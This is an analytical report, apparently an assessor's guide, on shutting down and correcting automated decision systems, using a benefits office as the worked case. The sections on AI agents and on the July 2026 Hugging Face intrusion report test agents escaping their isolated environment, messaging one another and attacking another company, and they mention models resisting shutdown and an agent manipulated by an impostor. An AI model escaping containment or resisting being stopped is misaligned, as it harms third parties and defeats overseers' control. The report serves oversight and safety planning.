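A chemical plant has to be shut down in a fixed order, because closing a valve or cutting the power at the wrong moment can release hazardous chemicals. Trained staff carry out the shutdown, and automatic systems do so if a measurement crosses a threshold. Operators still have to interpret alarms correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed a high-pressure alarm to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

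The person who notices a danger may not be the one who understands what a shutdown would do. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar rule would suit the benefits office, because caseworkers see the errors first, while a supervisor is more likely to know which payments depend on the system.

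Perez calls halting a train a networked stop because it affects the trains behind it. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform because passengers can get off safely there. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. Nobody told them that the alarm had got through, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Caseworkers who report a fault and hear nothing may likewise improvise, so the office should acknowledge every report, even if it decides not to halt the system.

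Railways also had a rule for broken communication. Staff used to place small explosive charges on the rails to warn drivers of an obstruction. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who set one off had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Similarly, a supervisor at the benefits office may be unable to reach the director. The written procedure should specify whether the system keeps running in the meantime, and stopping it, as the railway's rule did with trains, seems the better default.

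Turning off an office's recommendation software doesn't stop work that is already under way. Letters may already be with a printing contractor, or a payment file may have gone to the bank, and the shutdown won't recall them.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to how the machine comes to rest. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains them for buyers of industrial equipment. The last column below applies them by analogy to the benefits office.

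| Category | How the machine stops | Rough equivalent in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Switching off the server |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Completing or returning open claims, then switching off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Recommendations cease, but staff can still read the files |

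Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that an emergency stop is a safety function a person triggers with a single action, whereas a stop category describes what the machine does next. Safety standards treat an emergency stop as a backup because it doesn't keep people away from the hazard. A benefits office shouldn't accept a supplier's stop button as a substitute for testing the software.

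Category 0 is the safest for many machines, but a crane that holds its load with an electromagnet drops the load when the power goes. Perez describes a much worse case. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it on their own. Air brakes helped hold the train, but they needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters who did not know this shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

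The office should look for similar dependencies. Suppose a technician switches off the server mid-morning. Some claims may have a decision on file but no letter, so nobody will work on them again. If the server also runs the monthly renewals, current recipients may lose their benefits because no program has confirmed that they still qualify. An assessor can find these problems by listing every process that takes data from the system and checking what each one does when the data don't arrive.

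For someone who already receives benefits, the safe state is for payments to continue. For a new claimant there may be no completely safe state, because waiting becomes harmful after a few weeks, even though a few days' wait is harmless. The office should write down how long the system can stay halted before waiting becomes the greater harm. That limit depends on how well staff can work without it.

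A delay before an action becomes final makes a safe state easier to reach. Perez suggests delaying actions that are hard to reverse, for example by holding a money transfer before it settles. If the benefits office held each day's refusal letters until the next morning, a halt at four in the afternoon could still stop all of that day's letters from going out. Refused claimants would hear a day later, but grants could go out immediately.

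### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital is the best-documented example of a firm failing to halt its own system. The US broker accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The main source on the failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US financial regulator.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code in the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August a new type of order activated it. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. The software turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

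From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff could see a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and could not block orders.

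The technology team then tried to find the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the old function start on those servers as well.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it behaved abnormally. It wrote that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". A rule allowing staff to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault could have prevented much of Knight's loss. The same rule would suit the benefits office, because a supervisor can see that refusals have doubled long before anyone knows why.

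Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a blog about running web systems, reasonably argues that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem. The SEC was establishing which rules Knight had broken, and its order lists the missing controls without describing how the morning looked to the people involved. Someone may have proposed disconnecting and been overruled, or been too frightened of the cost to propose it. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

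### What the rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop function. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor these systems on the basis of the provider's instructions. If a system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use without undue delay and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

Perez objects that the deployer decides for itself whether it has "reason to consider" that a risk exists, while the provider writes the instructions that guide the deployer's monitoring. The Act also doesn't identify who within the deployer decides, or what evidence would justify restarting the system. An office can fill these gaps by agreeing in advance which signs count as a reason. Otherwise, the people who decide whether there is a reason will probably be the same people who would have to explain a backlog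 to the director.

Item MANAGE 2.4 in the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. The mechanisms should be "in place and applied", and staff should understand who is responsible for them. An assessor can therefore check both whether a mechanism exists and whether anyone has applied it. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary international specification, deals with controllability more broadly, including whether people can observe a system's state, whether they can move it to another state, and what resources are needed to transfer control.

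The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with somebody who does.

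ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, accepts in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the function may consist of procedures as well as switches. A firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them, but it must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, with a single decision. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders too, for example when the member is technically unable to do so.

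Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight, because its software kept producing new ones that became trades within moments. The EU rules therefore also require firms to be able to switch off the algorithm itself where necessary. The benefits office likewise needs one control that stops new recommendations and another that holds back letters already on their way.

The tracing requirement is just as useful outside finance. If the office records which version of the software produced each recommendation, it can halt one faulty rule and recheck only the claims that rule affected. Without this record, it may have to halt the whole system and recheck every claim.

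Trading firms must also test these controls every year under heavy load, including at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This is sensible because Knight's monitoring screen fell behind and became inaccurate when trading was heaviest, a problem that a test under light load might miss.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Perez excluded 187 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

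Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Their answers matched on the first question in 80% of the retained incidents and on the second in 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by personal review or by rules fixed before that stage began.

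Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. Private organisations accounted for the most stops, 76 of 241, for example by withdrawing a product. Government agencies accounted for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud companies for 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the fewest, 32.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but people lacked either the legal or institutional authority to use an available means or the technology to stop the system.

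| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, such as self-driving cars and robots. For an agency that scores or refuses people, it matters more that the means of stopping the system usually existed.

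People report harms to the database, so a stop that prevented harm will seldom appear there. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people fail when they try to stop a system. It is also hard to distinguish a stop from a later response. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian as a stop, but records no stop for a security robot that hit a child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

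Agreement between two models does not guarantee that they are right. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The finding about missing authority also depends on a rule that harms from AI-generated content on platforms count as legal gaps. One of the models cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases where authority was missing. Perez reports that counting all 78 disputed cases settled by the rule as technical gaps instead would reduce the legal share from 80% to 68%. The contrast between physical and other harms is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

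The benefits office can already switch off its system, so the most likely failure is that nobody will do so when needed, as in the 340 cases. This happens in aviation too, even though pilots are trained and the rules are clear. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to research that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

### Harm before the halt

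To see what hesitation would cost, an assessor can use a simple formula:

*Wrong outputs before the halt = throughput × error rate × (detection time + authorisation time + halting time)*

Throughput is the number of outputs per hour, and the error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong during the fault. Detection time runs from the start of the fault until someone responsible notices it. Authorisation time runs from then until someone decides to halt the system, and halting time runs from that decision until the outputs stop.

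The benefits office's 1,000 claims average 125 an hour over an eight-hour working day. Suppose a fault makes 20% of the recommendations wrong. Staff take six working hours to notice, the supervisor needs two more to get the director's permission, and a technician takes another 15 minutes to halt the system. In those 8.25 hours, the system makes 125 × 0.20 × 8.25, or about 206, wrong recommendations. At its usual error rate of 5%, it would have made about 52 in the same period.

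Each hour of delay adds 25 wrong recommendations, whatever the cause, so the office should start with the hours that are easiest to remove.

| Change | Detection | Authorisation | Halting | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 206 |
| Instant halt | 6 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 200 |
| Supervisor may decide alone | 6 hours | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 159 |
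| Hourly alarm on refusals | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 94 |
| Alarm, and supervisor decides | 1.5 hours | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 46 |

A perfect stop button would prevent only six errors, while letting the supervisor decide alone would prevent 47 and cost almost nothing. Faster detection would help most, but once the office has an alarm, waiting for the director causes more than half of the remaining harm.

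The alarm could simply count the refusals the system recommends each hour. The system normally recommends refusing 30% of claims, which is between 37 and 38 an hour. If the extra errors are all wrong refusals, the fault raises this to about 56. An alarm set at 54 would go off within the first hour about 70% of the time, so detection would take about an hour and a half on average. If claims arrive in a random mix, the alarm would also go off two or three times a year when there is no fault.

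If each false alarm led to an hour's halt, about 125 claims would wait an hour longer, which seems a minor drawback. The supervisor may disagree if colleagues remember the false alarms and nobody notices the errors that a halt prevented. The office should put in writing that it won't penalise anyone for a reasonable decision to halt.

This alarm would miss a fault that produced equal numbers of wrong grants and wrong refusals, and it would be nearly useless against a small fault. A fault that raised the error rate from 5% to 7% and went unnoticed for 30 working days (240 hours) would add 2.5 errors an hour, or 600 in total, nearly four times as many as the dramatic fault adds. Only regular rechecking of decisions against the original documents is likely to find such a fault.

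The formula also assumes a constant error rate, but at Knight the attempted repair spread the fault and raised the rate. It gives every error the same weight, whether a claimant is slightly underpaid or loses a month's rent. It also counts all wrong recommendations, including those that caseworkers will correct. If caseworkers catch 25% of them, as they did in the planted-error test, about 155 of the 206 would reach claimants.

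### Running a stop drill

The three delays are guesses until someone measures them. The assessor can begin by asking when the office last halted the system and what records it has of that. If the office has never halted the system, it should run a drill.

Drills carry risks too. In October 2011, less than a year before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend exercise with test data to practise recovering from a failure. One desk was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. EU trading firms must run their stress tests without affecting live trading. The benefits office should likewise practise on a separate copy of the system first. But a copy won't show whether the printing contractor stops, so the office eventually needs a short live halt too. A half-hour halt would delay about 63 claims.

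A live drill might go as follows:

1. Add about 30 invented refusals to the queue within an hour, with a marker that makes the payment and printing systems discard them. This is more than enough to set off the alarm, so the drill tests how people respond to it rather than how sensitive it is.
2. Don't tell the supervisor on duty which day the drill will take place, and make sure the director is unavailable.
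3. Record when the invented refusals begin, when someone notices, when someone decides to halt, and when the last output leaves the building or a contractor.
4. Look for outputs everywhere they could appear, including letters, payments, emails and the claimants' online accounts.
5. Check that current payments continue, that unfinished claims are back in the queue, and that the logs have survived.
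6. Remove the invented claims, and have a second person confirm that none remain.

The record of such a drill might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Invented refusals start to enter the queue |
| 11:00 | Alarm goes off |
| 11:05 | Supervisor reads it |
| 11:40 | Supervisor decides to halt, after trying to phone the director |
| 11:44 | Recommendations cease |
| 12:25 | Printing contractor sends its last letter |

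In a real fault of the size described above, the system would have made about 43 wrong recommendations by 11:44. The technician needed only four minutes, but the supervisor spent 35 minutes seeking permission that the written procedure didn't require, which suggests that the supervisor did not feel able to use the authority it gave. Practice may help, and so may having a director tell staff in person not to phone. The contractor went on posting letters for 41 minutes after the halt, so the office also needs a way to recall letters from the contractor's queue.

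A shutdown drill should include the restart, because staff with a growing backlog will be tempted to rush it. Aviation regulators address this risk by setting conditions for a return to service rather than a date. After battery failures grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, operators could fly each aircraft again only once they had modified its battery system by an approved method.

The benefits office could run the repaired system without letting it issue anything, and have staff check 50 of its recommendations against the original documents. At 12 minutes each, this takes ten hours, or one hour for each of the ten caseworkers. If the office restarts the system only when five or fewer are wrong, a system that still gets 20% of claims wrong has about a 5% chance of passing, while one that has returned to its usual 5% error rate has a 96% chance.

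## Stopping AI agents and models run by several companies

The benefits office can switch off its recommendation software because it controls the server the software runs on. An AI agent, however, often runs on systems belonging to several companies. Suppose the office buys the agent described earlier, which asks claimants for missing documents and closes a claim if no reply comes within two weeks. The supplier runs the agent's program on a cloud company's server. The program sends each file to a language model run by another company, emails claimants through a mail service, and changes records in the office's claims database. If the agent starts closing claims whose documents have arrived, no single organisation can stop every part of the system.

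The model can close a claim only by producing text that instructs the program to do so. The program carries out the instruction using passwords or digital keys for the office's accounts. Perez points out that the program is conventional software, so ordinary measures such as revoking a key or closing an account will stop it whatever the model produces. In tests, some AI models have acted against attempts to stop them, so controls the agent can't reach are safer than an instruction to stop.

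### Where people can halt an agent

For the office's case, the table adapts Perez's list of places where people can halt a running agent and adds credentials (passwords and keys).

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Session (the program running on its server) | Supplier or cloud company | Instructions already sent, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
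| Credentials | The office, for its own database | The program, with any other credentials it holds and any login still open |
| Tool access, such as the link to the mail service | Office or supplier | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| Model service | Model company | The program, with instructions the model has already issued |
| Computing hardware | Data centre or chip maker | Instructions already sent, and anything running on other hardware |
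| Power supply | Data centre or electricity company | Effects outside the building, while the logs may be lost |

The supervisor should probably begin by revoking the agent's permission to change the claims database. The office issued that permission and can withdraw it within minutes, without asking anyone. The agent may keep sending unnecessary emails for a while, but it can no longer close claims. This works only if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares a login with the program that renews benefits each month, revoking the login also stops the renewals.

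The office needs outside help to stop the rest of the agent. Suppose the supplier, the model company and the mail service each respond within an hour 90% of the time. If their delays are unrelated, all three will respond within the hour only about 73% of the time. An assessor should therefore check which harmful actions the office can block alone, and assume that blocking any others will be slower and less certain.

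The office cannot reach the computing hardware. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Unlike a stop button, these would halt a system without anyone having to act. Perez notes that the scheme's value depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

Giving more people the power to stop an agent also gives an impostor more people to imitate. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had posed as its owner. Someone other than the agent should check who is giving the order and whether that person is authorized to give it.

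The law does little to make these companies cooperate. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. According to Perez, the article doesn't cover what they owe one another when the system has to stop. Under the same article, a supplier that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the system's provider and takes on the duty to make it stoppable. But the company that trained the model may still be running it, so the supplier may be unable to stop the model itself.

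Without a legal duty, people have to rely on goodwill. When a computer worm called Conficker began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The benefits office could avoid this problem by using its contracts to require each company to staff an emergency number at all hours, halt its part of the system within a set time, and confirm in writing that it has done so. The confirmation matters because, as Perez observes, the AI Act requires the parties to notify one another but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

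### Actions already under way

An agent's unfinished actions can be a bigger problem than emails or payments it has already sent, because stopping the agent may turn the unfinished actions into errors.

Suppose the agent requests documents on 40 claims each working day and gives each claimant two weeks, or ten working days, to reply. About 400 claims are then within their deadline at any time, and normally 300 of those claimants reply before it passes. The replies go to a mailbox that only the agent reads, and the claims database closes overdue claims automatically. If someone ends the agent's session, the deadlines keep running but nobody records the replies. If replies arrive evenly over the two weeks, about half of the 300 will arrive after the halt, and the database will wrongly close those claims.

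The office can avoid this by freezing the deadlines and asking a caseworker to read the mailbox when it halts the agent. An assessor can find such problems by taking a few real claims at different stages and working out what would happen to each if the agent stopped.

A halt may also come after an agent has acted but before it has recorded the action. If the agent has just emailed a claimant, for example, it may send the same email again after the restart. A second email is harmless, but an agent that issues payments could pay someone twice. One solution is to give every payment a unique reference so that the bank's software can reject a repeat. Staff should also compare the agent's log with the records of the bank, the mail service and the database before restarting it. They can do this only if the log survives, so the office should keep a copy where the agent can't change or delete it.

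### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers. Anthropic had publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez reports that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality.

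The government claimed the authority to order the suspension, Anthropic had the technical means to carry it out, and customers had neither. The directive was an export-control measure, and the government has not published it or stated its legal basis. Officials cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

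Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, the government validated it, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. An office that had built its agent on Fable 5 could have lost access for that long through no fault of its own, and its fallback plan should allow for such an outage.

The halt was also much wider than the order. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no way to exclude users by nationality.

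### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' cybersecurity abilities. The agents in the test left their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

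*California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026), a commentary from the news organisation CalMatters, cites figures from METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face had the power to stop the activity on its own systems, and it used that power well. It could not stop the agents themselves, because they belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Another place to intervene was the shared channel the agents used to communicate, but Perez found no law or standard that covers it.

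An organisation can therefore defend itself against somebody else's agent without identifying the owner, as long as it can block activity on its own systems. The benefits office should be able to block an unknown agent that starts submitting claims or changing claimants' bank details through its website, though the agent could still try another office.

### What existing laws require

Neither halt relied on a law written for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Some of these laws don't fully apply yet, such as the AI Act, which includes a stop-button requirement.

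The choice of documents makes stopping rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the 40 documents are US state laws on companion chatbots, and nine more are technical standards or company policies and commitments, most of which are voluntary. Of the other 18, seven have binding requirements.

But some of the seven qualify only on a generous reading. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, computing hardware or power supply, or that provides for a coordinated halt at several places.

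Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. In the EU, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies to the model's availability on the market. No public authority can operate the stop function that the AI Act requires in high-risk systems.

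According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model under some conditions, but not for halting one already in use.

### Korea's emergency shutdown and the American proposals

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, user or provider of "intelligent information" technology or services to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. In the official English text, the recipient "shall comply with the request in the absence of good cause".

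The practical arrangements are much weaker. The science and technology minister may publish protective measures, including ones for emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a shutdown function it was never required to build. Perez also doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no body is dedicated to it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into implementing the shutdown but adds no power to halt a running system.

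In the United States, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down. Developers would also have to preserve the model and its operating data so that investigators could work out what had happened. The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and Congress had not enacted it as of early October.

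California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger safety laws. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that the experts were to consider requiring developers of the most advanced models to build an emergency shutoff, which an independent organisation might verify. The order itself did not require a shutoff.

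The recommendations to legislators followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that companies should develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

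| | Korea, Article 60 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | Head of any central government agency | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state |
| Trigger | Imminent harm to life or body | An incident that has already occurred | An emergency |
| Who would have to act | Developers, users and providers | Developers above set thresholds | AI companies |
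| Status | In force | Not enacted as of early October 2026 | Legislation promised for 2027 |

On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the act would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

### Should governments be able to order a halt?

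The main argument for a public power to stop AI systems is that the company running a system has reasons to keep it running, and the people it harms often can't stop it. If OpenAI's agents had moved on from Hugging Face to a hospital, the hospital could have defended its own network but could not have ordered OpenAI to end the test.

A second argument is that a government may intervene even without a law designed for the purpose, as the events of June showed. Export controls let officials act quickly, but the process did not require them to publish their reasons or say when the models could return. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress may therefore be choosing between setting rules for this power and leaving officials to improvise, since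 the current law would not rule out another directive like June's.

Critics reply that the proposed rules are too vague. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Bureau of AI makes a similar point about California's term "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", which leave officials to decide under pressure what counts.

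A more exact trigger can miss important cases. Korea's test of imminent harm to life or body is fairly clear, but it would probably not have covered an intrusion into Hugging Face's computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only after an incident occurs, so it could not prevent the first one. A sensible compromise would be a general standard with published examples, such as an agent operating outside the environment its developer intended. Even a perfect trigger would have achieved little in July until someone discovered whose agents they were, because the government would not have known which company to give the order to.

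The risk of abuse is at least as serious. An official who can shut down a widely used model can threaten a company that has displeased the government, or favour its competitors. If the evidence stays secret, as it did in June, outsiders can't tell a real emergency from a pretext. Perez proposes that every order identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Affected parties should also get a prompt review.

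The AI Kill Switch Act meets only part of this standard. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have to decide within five days. A federal appeals court could then review the order. The order would stay in force during this process, and the bill sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last about a week before the Secretary, who ordered it, had to decide on the company's request. If the benefits office's system depended on the model, five working days without it would affect 5,000 claims.

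Harm to people who depend on a service is the hardest objection to answer, because it applies even when the order is justified. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but also to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

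Narrower halts would reduce this harm, because suspending one account or one pattern of use affects far fewer people than withdrawing a model. But a company can do this only if it has already built the controls. Before giving officials the power to order partial stops, or at least at the same time, legislators should require developers to build and test them. With that requirement, public reasons and an expiry date in place, the case for an emergency power seems stronger than the case against it.

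Perez would extend the power to companies that supply computing or host models. This would help when a developer can't or won't act, but it carries a greater risk of disrupting harmless services. A cloud company may not be able to see which of a customer's programs is causing harm, so it might have to cut off others too.

Limiting what agents are allowed to do would leave less to stop. The CalMatters commentary in the Santa Monica Daily Press urges California to make the authority that people delegate to agents a central part of its safety rules. In the benefits office, the agent could propose closing a claim and leave the closure to a caseworker, so a fault would produce bad proposals but no lost benefits. This protection fails if an agent exceeds its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did.

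## Who can change how the system works

Halting the benefits office's system prevents more mistakes but doesn't fix the fault that caused them. If the system wrongly counts travel refunds as income, it will do so again when someone switches it back on, unless the fault has been corrected. Who can correct it, and how quickly, depends on what needs changing.

### Six kinds of change

The table shows common arrangements for a system that an office buys from a provider. Contracts vary, so an assessor should ask for the names of the people who hold each permission.

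| Change | Who can usually make it | How fast | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, such as how certain the system must be | Office's technical staff, on a settings screen | Minutes | Restore the old figure |
| Rule or written instruction, such as what counts as income | Office's technical staff if the provider allows it, otherwise the provider | Hours to weeks | Restore the old wording |
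| Scope, meaning which claims the system may handle | Office's managers, plus the provider if the scope widens | A day to narrow, months to widen | Restore the old list |
| Data source, such as a link to tax records | Office's technical staff and the owner of the data | Weeks | Cut the link and remove data already copied into files |
| Retraining on new examples | Provider, or the office's own specialists if it holds the model | Weeks or months | Reinstall the earlier version |
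| Replacing or restoring a model version | Whoever runs the model, usually the provider | Minutes if a copy is ready | Switch back, if the other version still exists |

Caseworkers normally cannot make these changes, although they are the most likely to notice that one is needed. Undoing a change affects only later claims, so if the office used a wrong rule for two weeks, staff still have to recheck the claims they decided in that time.

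The wrong kind of change can leave the fault in place. Raising the confidence threshold would do little about the travel refunds, because a system that applies a wrong rule may still give the result a very high confidence score. Editing the rule would work if the software has an explicit one. A language model may not have one. If it doesn't, staff can add a written instruction but must test whether the model follows it. In the meantime, a manager can narrow the system's scope by sending every claim with travel expenses to a caseworker.

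### A threshold the office can't afford to raise

A threshold is the easiest thing to change, but the office may lack the staff to handle the resulting work. Suppose the system gives each recommendation a confidence score and sends the least certain claims for a full manual examination. Each examination takes 30 minutes, compared with 12 for deciding a claim from its documents, because the caseworker also has to ask the claimant about missing or conflicting evidence. At present, 100 claims a day fall below the threshold and take up 50 of the office's 60 staff hours, which leaves 40 seconds for each of the other 900.

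The manager wants to raise the threshold so that 300 claims a day get a full examination. The table is based on the assumption that the system's 50 daily errors are concentrated among its least certain recommendations.

| Claims examined | Staff hours needed | Errors among them | Hours per additional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (now) | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 60 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 35 | 3.3 |
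| 300 (wanted) | 150 | 42 | 7.1 |

With 60 hours available, the office can examine at most 120 claims, or 12 per caseworker, so the manager can use only a tenth of the increase. If the office examined 120, nobody would look at the other 880, and those decisions would become fully automated. Examining 300 claims would take 25 caseworkers and leave nobody to check the rest.

If the manager raises the threshold anyway, 180 claims a day will join a queue, and after ten working days 1,800 people will be waiting. Restoring the old threshold takes a minute, but 100 unclear claims will still arrive each day. Caseworkers can then shorten the queue by only 20 claims a day, so clearing it will take 90 working days.

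None of the less demanding options solves the problem. Ten caseworkers could examine all 300 claims at 12 minutes each, but that is too little time for claims whose documents don't settle the matter. Raising the threshold only for refusals, which make up 30% of recommendations, would add about 60 claims and bring the total to 80 hours, which is still too many.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends a maximum workload for each operator per shift. With a limit of 12 full examinations, the manager would have seen the problem in advance. An assessor should also check past changes to the threshold. Lowering it frees staff time, so a busy office is likely to lower it more readily than raise it.

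### When a change makes the office a provider

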